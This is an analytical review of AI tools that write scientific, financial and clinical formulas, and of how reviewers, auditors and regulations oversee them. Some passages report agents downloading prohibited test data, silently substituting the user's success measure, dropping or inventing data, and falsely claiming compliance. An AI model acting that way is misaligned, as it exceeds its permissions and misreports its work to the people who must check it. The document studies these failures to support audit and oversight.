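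The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In one set of 55 proposals, the three raters found 31, 46 and 86 violations, even though Kruthof had written the requirements so that people could check them without expert knowledge. Ecologists would probably disagree more about whether a model is plausible. Before relying on a judge to assess plausibility, a developer could ask several ecologists to label the same sample of models, then count how many of the rejected models the judge also rejects.

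The judge may have been lenient partly because it read each model's closing checklist, which stated that the proposal met the requirements. Kruthof removed the checklist before showing the proposals to people. Language models can give up a correct answer when they read a false claim. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), agents first answered a question about a medical image correctly and then received a false finding. They changed their answers far more often when the finding was a quotation attributed to a radiologist than when it came from a software tool. So it seems sensible to remove a discovery tool's own assessment before a judge sees its output.

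A stricter prompt also changes the verdicts. The ordinary judge had treated most of the DriftBench failures as small, but a judge given a sceptical prompt scored 87% of them as clear violations. That could mean better detection or more false alarms. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) found that excessive suspicion is a real risk. It tested eight language models on biology datasets, some sound and some with planted faults. The models correctly accepted the sound data in only 19 of 64 cases. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted one of its eight sound datasets.

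Adding a second judge, as SciIF does, helps only if the two judges miss different violations.

### An error in the gene families

A judge or reviewer who sees only the final model can also miss errors in how the tool produced it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes one such error. In each round, a scientist using the paper's tool chooses a hypothesis, and AI agents test it by writing and running code. In one project, a computational biologist studied genes linked to autoimmune disease with the tool. The data came from experiments that turn down one gene at a time in immune cells and measure how other genes respond.

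The third round used groups of paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. The agent formed these groups from genes whose names begin with the same letters. For example, it put all the genes starting with *CD* in one family, although that prefix marks molecules found on the surface of cells, not shared ancestry. A later audit found this rule, and Queen and colleagues judged that it had compromised the round's conclusion.

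The code ran and produced groups, so the output would have looked normal. The error could be found because the tool saves a checkpoint after every query, the unit of work that one agent hands to another. The checkpoint contains the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the settings and a readable summary. The tool also stores versions of the code and data in Git, a version-control system, and labels each version with its round and query. An audit agent, a language model with access to these files, can trace a word in the report, such as "paralog", to the code that defined it.

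In another project, the same kind of audit found that the tool had downloaded test data it was prohibited from using, which could have made its predictions look better than they were. The audit identified the round in which this happened. The researchers returned to the checkpoint before it, blocked the source of the data and reran the later rounds.

To measure how much the record helps, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from one of the tool's reports and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They scored the auditor with

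$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

An auditor running GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the full record but only 0.268 with the report alone, below the 0.67 it would have got by calling every claim false. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found a smaller gain in detecting methodological faults in papers written by AI. Its automated auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

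The auditor's score of 0.965 would be less impressive if false claims were rare. It could get that score by catching 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flagging 3.5% of true ones. At those rates, if only one claim in 50 were false, it would raise nearly two false alarms for each real error. The errors in the test also contradicted the record, so the auditor could find them by looking up the original values. To recognise the gene-family error, it would have to know what a paralog is, because a report could describe the flawed analysis accurately.

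The record seems to help people too. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into a paper and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. The four with the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who also had the checkpoints and an audit agent found 3.5. The groups were so small that the size of the difference is uncertain, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the checkpoints.

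### What a reviewer should inspect

A full record can run to tens of thousands of lines, so reviewers could start with how the tool interpreted the requirement. As the gene families example shows, a tool can replace a difficult concept with an easy one and keep the original name. Similarly, Luo and colleagues tested two systems that carry out research and write papers about it, and found that they sometimes replaced the user's measure of success with a different one. If the requirement was "the curve must never fall", the reviewer would check which variable the tool changed, over what range, and what it held fixed.

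The reviewer also needs a list of what data the tool excluded, when and why. Both of Luo and colleagues' systems occasionally used only part of the data they received, or made up a dataset, without mentioning it in the paper. An agent that too readily finds fault with sound data, as most did in DISCERN, may discard measurements it should have kept.

The code matters because a wrong setting can produce a result that looks complete. One DISCERN task is to find the regions of the genome that carry a certain chemical mark. This mark covers long stretches, but the software's default setting is for finding narrow peaks. With the default, the program runs without an error but breaks the long stretches into fragments and underestimates how much of the genome carries the mark. Someone who knows the mark would check this setting first.

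The rejected candidates show what the tool could have returned instead. A reviewer who saw only the voltage formula from the microscope experiment, for example, wouldn't know that the search had also found one that used pulse duration. Rejected candidates can also reveal that the reported result looked good only by chance. Luo and colleagues found that both systems favoured experiments with strong results on the test data, even when their training or validation results were weak.

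Some tools organise this history in a form a reviewer could use. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, built one that keeps a tree of its hypotheses. Each entry lists the experiments that support the hypothesis and those that conflict with it, and each branch records which conflicts a revision resolved. They found that about a quarter of a simpler agent's failures came from keeping a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. Yu and colleagues designed the tree to guide their own agent, but a reviewer could also use it to look for such cases.

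The reviewer should consider the tool's claim of compliance last, because it is the weakest evidence, as the checklists in DriftBench showed. A tool can also recognise a problem without fully reflecting it in its conclusions. In DISCERN, 425 of the responses to faulty analyses earned full marks for recognising the problem, but 126 of these earned only half marks for reflecting it in their conclusions. For example, a tool might correctly note that its formula is unreliable outside the measured range and then use it there anyway. The reviewer therefore has to compare the stated limits with the final recommendation.

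### Interfaces that help people review

Showing people the requirements and assumptions should make this work easier. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this idea with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In their first study, 12 people used the agent's normal display, which lists every step it takes. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts, usually because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed the estimate.

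The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built the list into a new interface and tested it on 12 other people. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

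| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new interface didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements were right answers that people no longer rejected. With the new interface, people caught errors faster but were also more confident when they missed one.

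The tick marks may explain the higher confidence. The interface showed a green tick next to each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. A discovery tool could avoid this by showing ticks only for requirements that a checker has tested, and leaving the others for the reviewer to decide.

Other interfaces help people choose what to review. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) mapped 103 papers from an automated research system by topic, review score and recurring weaknesses, so that a scientist can choose which to read closely. They state that the interface doesn't validate any claims. An automated reviewer assigns the scores, so a paper with a fault that this reviewer tends to miss could easily end up low on the reading list.

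### When reviewers defer to the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. It can lead them to overlook a problem the machine didn't flag or to follow incorrect advice. Researchers can measure the second kind of error by counting how often people drop a correct judgement after seeing an incorrect one from the machine (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026).

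*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

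Language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if the correction required extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that users defer more to AI as its output gets harder to verify. This is a problem for soft requirements, because judging whether a formula is plausible can mean working through every term.

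Other studies found much weaker effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But this analysis covered only easy rounds, in which participants could see the right answer for themselves. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, possibly because they had more reason to check the advice. An ecologist reviewing a model for their own research may therefore be less vulnerable than the radiologists' results suggest. None of these experiments involved reviewing a formula or a statistical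 model.

A tool could also withhold its verdict when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians but led them to miss more of the cases they were looking for. Reviewers might similarly take the absence of a warning as a sign that a model is fine.

A simple precaution is to have reviewers write down their own verdict before they see the tool's claim that a model meets the requirement. The person in charge can also include a few models known to break the requirement, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they catch.

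## Use in finance and the oversight it needs

A factor, or alpha, is a formula that investors use to score every stock each day, hoping that high-scoring stocks will earn more than low-scoring ones. Factor mining, the search for such formulas, resembles symbolic regression on very noisy data. In recent tools, the instruction is a market hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "price rises on growing trading volume tend to continue", and the requirement is that the formula express it. The fit score is usually a backtest, which calculates how well the formula would have predicted returns, or how much it would have earned, on past prices.

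### From a market hypothesis to a formula

Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAgent*, describe a tool that divides the work between three language-model agents:

1. The idea agent turns an expert's research direction into a hypothesis, with a justification and details such as the number of days to look back.
2. The factor agent describes in words how to measure the hypothesis. It then writes a formula using a fixed library of operators, such as moving averages and rolling maxima.
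3. A language model scores how well the hypothesis, description and formula agree.
4. The evaluation agent backtests the formula and reports the results.
5. The idea agent uses the results to revise the hypothesis, and the loop repeats.

The consistency score in step 3 is

$$C(h,d,f) = c_1(h,d) + c_2(d,f),$$

where $h$ is the hypothesis, $d$ the description and $f$ the formula. Both parts run from 0 to 1. If a description promises to measure how easily investors can trade a stock, but the formula contains nothing related to trading volume or the gap between buying and selling prices, $c_2$ should be low.

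The score never compares the hypothesis with the formula directly, so a vague description can match both even when they are unrelated. "Combines price and volume" accurately describes thousands of formulas and roughly summarizes many hypotheses. The score also adds the description's match with the hypothesis to its match with the formula. A description that matches the hypothesis perfectly but is paired with an unrelated formula therefore scores $1 + 0$, the same as one that half-matches each.

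Users who want to test a particular idea face a further problem because the hypothesis changes after each backtest, and the score compares the formula only with the current version. A formula can therefore match its hypothesis perfectly even when that hypothesis has moved away from the expert's original idea.

AlphaAgent also penalises complexity and similarity to known factors. The total penalty is

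$$R = \alpha_1\,\mathrm{SL}(f) + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{PC}(f) + \alpha_3\,\mathrm{ER}(f,h),$$

where $\mathrm{SL}$ is the formula's length, $\mathrm{PC}$ is its number of free parameters, and the $\alpha$'s are weights. The last term is

$$\mathrm{ER}(f,h) = S(f) + C(h,d,f) + \log(1+n),$$

where $n$ is the number of raw data fields in the formula, such as closing price or volume. $S(f)$ measures the largest piece of structure that the formula shares with any factor in an existing collection. The purpose is to avoid crowding, in which a formula stops working because too many investors trade on it.

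A lower $\mathrm{ER}$ is supposed to be better, yet the printed equation adds the consistency score. Take two formulas with $S = 0.3$ and two data fields each. The one that matches its hypothesis well ($C = 1.8$) gets $\mathrm{ER} \approx 3.2$, while the one that matches badly ($C = 0.4$) gets a better score of about 1.8. This is probably a mistake in the paper, since Tang and colleagues describe the term as ensuring alignment, and their tool also filters out poorly aligned candidates. But if the software contained the same mistake, good backtest returns could easily hide it.

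The similarity penalty can also work against a user whose hypothesis is familiar, because the clearest formula for it is probably familiar too, and the penalty pushes the search towards a less familiar version. Because $S$ compares structure, it also misses some duplicates. For example, if $c$ is the closing price and $o$ is the opening price, $(c-o)/c$ and $1-o/c$ are always equal but share almost no structure.

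### What the consistency checks contribute

*QuantaAlpha* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this design. Its verifier, also a language model, checks the hypothesis, description and formula against one another, then checks the program that calculates the formula. If it finds a mismatch, the tool rewrites the part at fault, up to a fixed number of attempts. Checking the code is an improvement because a correct formula is no use if the program calculates something else. The tool also compares the formulas' outputs and discards near-duplicates, which would catch the pair above.

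Both papers include ablations, which remove part of a tool to see what it contributes. When Tang and colleagues removed the constraints on complexity, similarity and consistency together, the share of formulas whose annual return passed a threshold (4.0% in China and 1.8% in the US) fell from 0.29 to 0.16. This doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the consistency constraint. Han and colleagues removed the consistency check on its own, and the trading results got worse. Removing the complexity limit hurt their strategy most, cutting the annual return by 0.95 percentage points and increasing the largest loss by 2.31 points.

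Neither paper reports a comparison with human judgement. The ablations suggest that consistency checks help a tool find profitable formulas, but they don't show whether the checks make formulas more likely to express their hypotheses. The checks could raise returns just by removing muddled formulas. A perfect check might lower returns, because a formula that faithfully expresses a false hypothesis should lose money.

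Profit alone is a weak reason to choose these tools. In Han and colleagues' tests on large Chinese companies from 2022 to 2025, QuantaAlpha beat the market by 4.68% a year with its best language model. A neural network called TRA, which doesn't use a stated hypothesis, beat it by 6.81% and had a smaller worst loss. A readable formula is useful largely because someone can understand why it should work, and it loses that advantage if the explanation is wrong.

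### Good returns from the wrong formula

Han and colleagues print one factor's full history, which shows how far a formula can be from its hypothesis. QuantaAlpha had combined two earlier ideas into a new one: large institutions produce lasting price trends, small investors produce trends that reverse, and a formula should shift weight between the two signals as the market becomes more or less volatile. The formula it wrote was

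$$\mathrm{RANK}\Bigl(\rho_{20} \times \overline{\bigl((c-o)/c\bigr)}_5\Bigr).$$

Here $\rho_{20}$ is the 20-day correlation between a stock's daily return and the change in its trading volume. The other part is the stock's average rise from opening to closing price over five days.

This formula doesn't change the weights when the market becomes more volatile. It also has only one signal, while the hypothesis has two. The tool's explanation describes the opening-to-closing rise as a reflection of institutional activity, but its recommendations after the backtest describe the same quantity as a measure of small investors' attention.

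Multiplying the two parts also makes the formula rank heavy buying and heavy selling equally, which is hard to reconcile with any theory of momentum. Suppose one stock has a correlation of 0.5, so volume grows when the price goes up, and it rises by an average of 1% during the day. A second stock has a correlation of $-0.5$, so volume grows when the price goes down, and it falls by an average of 1%. The product is 0.005 for both stocks.

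The factor still beat the market by 7.80% a year, against 5.20% for the baseline, though its worst loss was larger. The tool reported that the results "partially support the hypothesis", but it also reported that the volatility weighting was missing and rejected the factor for direct use. These results can't be evidence about the weighting, because the formula left it out. A user who saw only the hypothesis and the return would reasonably conclude that the idea had worked.

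### Good returns by chance

A tool that tries hundreds of formulas with no predictive power will find some good backtests by chance, just as agents found effects in simulated trials that had none. The information ratio is a common measure of performance. It is the average return above the market divided by the standard deviation of that return, scaled to a year. For a worthless formula, the measured ratio over $T$ years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Over four years, that is 0.5, so a ratio above 1 is two standard deviations from zero and has a probability of about 2.3%. If a tool tries $N$ independent worthless formulas, the probability that at least one exceeds 1 is

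$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^N.$$

| Worthless formulas tried | Chance that the best has a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 350 | over 99.9% |

These are realistic numbers of attempts. Tang and colleagues ran 20 trials of five rounds each, with several formulas per round, and Han and colleagues' tool had produced about 350 factors by the time its results peaked. Real candidates overlap, so the number of independent attempts is smaller, but the reader of a backtest still needs to know how many formulas the tool tried. With 100 independent attempts, the best ratio over four years would have to exceed about 1.64 to limit the probability of a lucky result to 5%.

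A language-model tool can also overfit by revising its explanation along with its formula. Han and colleagues warn that noisy backtests can lead a search towards spurious patterns and away from the economic mechanism it started with. The tool can then still generate a plausible hypothesis for whatever it found.

The best protection is to test on data from a period that the search never used. Tang and colleagues report excess returns of 11.0% a year in China and 8.74% in the US for 2021 to 2024, but don't make clear whether results from those years also guided the search. Han and colleagues were more careful, selecting factors using only 2021 data and keeping 2022 to 2025 for the final test. Over those 966 trading days, the average correlation between the predictions and the next day's returns was between 0.04 and 0.05, depending on the language model, which is small but very unlikely to be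 due to chance.

A recent language model may have read about the markets of 2022 to 2025 during its training, including which strategies did well, so that period may not be new to the model even if it was hidden from the search. Testing strategies on prices from after the model's release would settle this, but collecting enough data takes years.

Results also depend heavily on the setup. When Han and colleagues ran AlphaAgent with GPT-5.2 on their own data, it beat the market by 1.11% a year, about a tenth of the figure the original paper reported for the Chinese market. The original test used different companies, different years and a different language model.

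### US guidance on bank models

A fund that relies on a bad factor mostly loses its investors' money, but a bank that relies on a bad credit model can also turn down people who would have repaid. The main US guidance on such models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

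Under SR 26-2, the amount of scrutiny depends on the model's inherent risk and on how much the bank relies on it and for what. Inherent risk grows with complexity and the number of assumptions. Development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. Validation, which usually comes before first use, has three parts: examining the design and assumptions, comparing predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring the model as conditions change. The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

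These principles apply well to the problem of faithfulness. A model can predict accurately and still fail a review of its design, and the regulators note that even a sound model carries high risk if misused.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually heavy or complex use of models. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. A footnote preserves the regulators' power to act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

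The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave banks to choose controls for such tools under their own risk management. A discovery tool built on a language model would normally be excluded.

### A scorecard from an excluded tool

A bank might use one of these tools to write an ordinary scorecard, a short formula that adds up points for factors such as income and missed payments. The guidance doesn't cover the tool, but it leaves open whether it covers the scorecard.

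The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition does not depend on who or what wrote the formula. They also state that the principles apply to traditional statistical models. The most natural interpretation is therefore that the principles cover a scorecard fitted to repayment data, whether an analyst or a language model proposed it.

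The definition's exclusion of "simple arithmetic calculations" probably doesn't cover a scorecard whose points were determined by statistics, even though applying the scorecard is simple arithmetic. A bank whose tool has returned a very short formula might still be tempted to argue that the exclusion applies.

If the scorecard is covered, validators still have to examine how the tool produced it, even though the tool itself is excluded. They are supposed to assess the choice of data, the assumptions and the qualitative judgements behind a model. When a language model made those choices, validators need more than the formula. They also need the instruction, the data the tool left out and the candidates it rejected. This too is an interpretation, on a point the regulators could easily have clarified.

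The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

The same OCC bulletin said the three regulators would soon publish a request for information, a formal call for comments, about model risk in general and AI in particular. The request wouldn't create any rules by itself. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) still described it only as a plan from April. It's unclear whether the regulators have issued it since.

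The OCC acted on its own, announcing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a bulletin of 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, including its expected future capabilities, so the framework covers ordinary language models. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out, and it lists credit decisions among the uses (OCC, 2026).

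Examiners may judge a system's risk by how serious a failure would be, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how technically sophisticated it is. A tool that writes a ten-line scorecard for thousands of loan applications could therefore deserve more scrutiny than a powerful model that drafts internal memos.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists steps a bank may take, including documenting what a system is and isn't designed to do, naming accountable executives and owners for each use, and monitoring for rare but serious failures as well as average performance. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no requirements for banks. Arguably, the April guidance covers the scorecard and the November framework covers the tool that wrote it. However,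 neither requires a bank to check that the scorecard does what the instruction asked.

### Explaining a refusal

Consumer law is less flexible. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must come from the factors the system actually scored. The law has no exception for formulas that a language model wrote, and it applies to lenders well below the size threshold in SR 26-2.

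The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way to find the reasons for a refusal. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. This is easy for a scorecard that adds up points, but harder for a formula that multiplies utilisation by missed payments, because neither factor has points of its own. A user who will have to explain refusals should therefore replace a general instruction such as "keep it interpretable", which leaves the structure open, with a requirement that a program can check, such as "the score must be a sum of separate terms".

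European law entitles applicants to a fuller explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation can expose an unfaithful model. For example, a lender using the formula that gave debt-to-income a negative weight would have to tell some applicants that more debt would have helped.

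The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers added rights when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for human intervention, get a clear explanation of the logic and risks, give their own view and request a review.

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders that use these systems must assess their effect on fundamental rights and assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

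The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. A lender whose analysts wrote every rule in a scorecard could try to rely on that exclusion. That argument would be much harder to make if a discovery tool had derived the rules from data, even if the finished scorecard looked the same.

### Controls for banks and funds

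None of these texts covers how a bank or fund can check that a formula meets a written requirement, but the failures above suggest a process. Before the search, someone should make a dated record of the user's sentence and the exact condition they take it to mean. For a credit model, this includes which variables to hold fixed and over what range. For the volatility hypothesis, the condition could be that the institutional signal must count for less as market volatility rises, with everything else fixed. Reading QuantaAlpha's formula is enough to see that it fails this condition. Because factor-mining tools revise their hypotheses, the record should also include the original hypothesis, every later version and the number of formulas tried.

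Someone independent of the search should then test the formula. A program can do this for conditions like the one above, if it runs on the stored formula and not on a language model's copy. For a hypothesis that needs judgement, an analyst could read the formula without its description and write down which stocks it would favour and why. If that account doesn't resemble the hypothesis, the formula probably doesn't express it. Deliberately pairing some formulas with the wrong hypotheses would test both the analysts and the consistency scores. Those scores come from language-model judges, and similar judges approved many failures in other settings.

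A named person should approve the result and have the authority to refuse it. The Federal Reserve's description of effective challenge is a good guide to choosing this person, and it rules out anyone whose bonus depends on launching the model. The approver needs to see the recorded condition, the test and the number of attempts, as well as the backtest. The amount of review should depend on the stakes, so a scorecard used to decide who gets a mortgage needs more review than a factor used to trade a small sum as an experiment.

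Approval can't be permanent, because markets and borrowers change. In 2023, leadership in the Chinese stock market shifted from large companies to small ones, and many established factors stopped working. QuantaAlpha's factors did better as a group, but about 37% of them failed to rank stocks in the right direction that year. Performance monitoring would detect this but not show the cause. The bank or fund should also repeat the original test whenever it refits a model or applies it to a new population, since refitting can reverse the sign of a weight. If the formula still passes but its predictions have become worse, the hypothesis may no longer hold. If the formula fails, it no longer expresses the hypothesis, so good returns don't justify continuing to trust the explanation.

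## Use in healthcare and the oversight it needs

Doctors use short scores much like a bank's scorecard. CURB-65, for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and older age, and a score of 3 or more suggests treatment in hospital. Most of these scores come from expert committees or regression. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a discovery tool that writes such scores.

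### How AgentScore builds a checklist

The user supplies patient data, a list of variables and a description of the task in English. AgentScore then works as follows:

1. A language model proposes yes-or-no rules, such as "heart rate at least 100". It sees summary statistics but no individual records.
2. Software discards rules that predict the outcome poorly or largely repeat an earlier rule.
3. The language model reviews each remaining rule for clinical plausibility.
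4. The language model picks at most six rules and revises its choice as software reports how well the checklist predicts. The software keeps the best version.

The rule language permits cutoffs, ranges, categories, ratios, changes over time, counts of findings, and short combinations with "and" or "or". The score is the number of rules that a patient meets:

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j(x), \qquad M \le m.$$

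Here $x$ is the patient's data, $r_j(x)$ is 1 if the patient meets rule $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the maximum number of rules. The checklist labels the patient high-risk if $S(x) \ge \tau$.

Software sets $\tau$ to maximise sensitivity plus specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the checklist labels correctly, and specificity is the same share for patients without it. A clinician can't change this calculation by writing in the task description that the checklist should miss as few deaths as possible. The developer has to choose a different objective in the settings.

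One of AgentScore's checklists predicts death within three years for people with cystic fibrosis. It relies on FEV1, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected in a healthy person. For example, a patient might have an FEV1 of 45%, a best value of 55% in five years, and 10 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital.

| Rule | This patient | Points |
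|---|---|---|
| FEV1 at least 15% below its five-year best | Down from 55% to 45% | 0 or 1 |
| FEV1 at most 50% | 45% | 1 |
| FEV1 at most 30% | 45% | 0 |
| Intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 at home | 10 days in hospital | 0 |

The patient's FEV1 has fallen by 10 percentage points, which is 18% of its earlier value. The total is therefore 1 on one reading of the first rule and 2, the high-risk threshold, on the other. The printed checklist is unclear about which reading is right.

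Each rule is worth one point, as the design requires, but a very low FEV1, such as 28%, meets both the second and third rules. That one measurement therefore adds two points, which is enough to label the patient high-risk.

### What the software guarantees

| Requirement | How AgentScore handles it |
|---|---|
| At most six rules, worth one point each | Software enforces it |
| Only variables on the user's list | Software enforces it |
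| Each rule helps to predict the outcome | Software tests it on patient data |
| Round, clinically meaningful cutoffs | The prompt asks for them |
| Clinical plausibility | A language model judges it |
| Inputs available at the bedside | Depends on the user's list |
| Similar accuracy across groups of patients | No check |

The plausibility review is weaker than it sounds. The reviewing model must judge whether a rule's direction of risk makes sense, but the printed prompt contains only the rule and no task description, so the model isn't told which outcome the rule is meant to predict or what else the user asked for. The correct direction can depend on the outcome, because a severe illness can raise the risk of death and also shorten the hospital stay.

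One rule that got through appears in a checklist for predicting death in hospital among patients with heart failure. It gives a point for creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A patient who arrives as an emergency with high blood urea and a creatinine of 4.9, and meets none of the other rules, scores three points, the high-risk threshold. If creatinine rises to 5.1, the patient drops to two points and loses the high-risk label.

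There may be a statistical reason for the upper limit, since some patients with very high creatinine could be on long-term dialysis and less acutely ill than their levels suggest. But a clinician who wanted that exception would presumably write a rule about dialysis. AgentScore relies on the language model to enforce the strict requirement that risk must not fall as kidney function worsens, although a program could check this for every combination of answers on a six-rule checklist.

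### Accuracy and clinicians' opinions

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on eight tasks, using records from one Boston hospital and from a collection covering 208 US hospitals. The tasks included predicting death, kidney injury and long stays. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than one without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

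| Method | Output | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Branching questions | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | Points, up to 100 in total | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | Checklist | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | Points of −1 or +1 | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | Points of −1 or +1 | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | Checklist from a fixed list of candidates | 0.62 |
| Language model without data checks | Checklist | 0.59 |

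The checklist format seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, and most of AgentScore's advantage over a language model used alone comes from testing rules on data. The comparison with FasterRisk and RiskSLIM is less informative because the researchers limited both to weights of −1 and +1 to match AgentScore's format. Both can normally give larger weights to important findings.

The checklists' accuracy varied when they were tested in new places. A checklist built at one hospital had an AUROC of 0.74 at another, compared with 0.76 for Optimal Checklists. For cystic fibrosis, a checklist built on UK patients had an AUROC of only 0.60 in Canada. Both beat the established clinical scores the researchers compared them with, but 0.60 is a weak basis for decisions about an individual patient.

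Eighteen clinicians from six countries also compared four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk. The researchers told them to assume that both predicted equally well. The clinicians preferred AgentScore's checklists in 85% of judgements about which better matched the reasoning in clinical guidelines, and in 81% of those about which they would use. They complained about FasterRisk weights such as +3 and +5, so the version they saw was not the restricted one from the accuracy tests. The survey is good evidence that clinicians like short checklists with equal points. It doesn't show that they would approve each rule, since nobody asked them to look for errors like the creatinine range.

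### Models of a patient's response to treatment

A digital twin in medicine is a model of one patient that doctors can update with new measurements and use to compare treatments. In 2024, two tools, HDTwinGen and D3, used language models to write the equations for such twins. *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?* (2026) includes HDTwinGen in a test on simulated lung tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Because the patients are simulated, researchers know the true equations and can check whether a tool has recovered the effect of treatment.

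Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues (2026) point out in *APOD* that the earlier tools modelled each patient separately and ranked equations by fit alone. APOD looks for one set of equations that all patients share, but lets the constants differ between patients. A language model proposes the equations, and Monolix, a standard pharmacology program, fits them. The language model then considers the fit, how precisely the data determine each constant, and whether the equations are biologically plausible.

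The user's instruction can be a single sentence, such as "Build a platelet count model under radioligand therapy". Monolix draws patients' constants from a log-normal distribution, so rates and volumes are always positive. All other aspects of physiological plausibility depend on the language model's judgement.

On 15 simulated datasets, APOD found the right structure in 96% of runs. This fell to 88% when the language model received only fit statistics and the number of constants, and software chose the model with the best score. That version lacked both the detailed error reports and the instructions to reason about plausibility, so the experiment can't show how much the plausibility judgement contributed.

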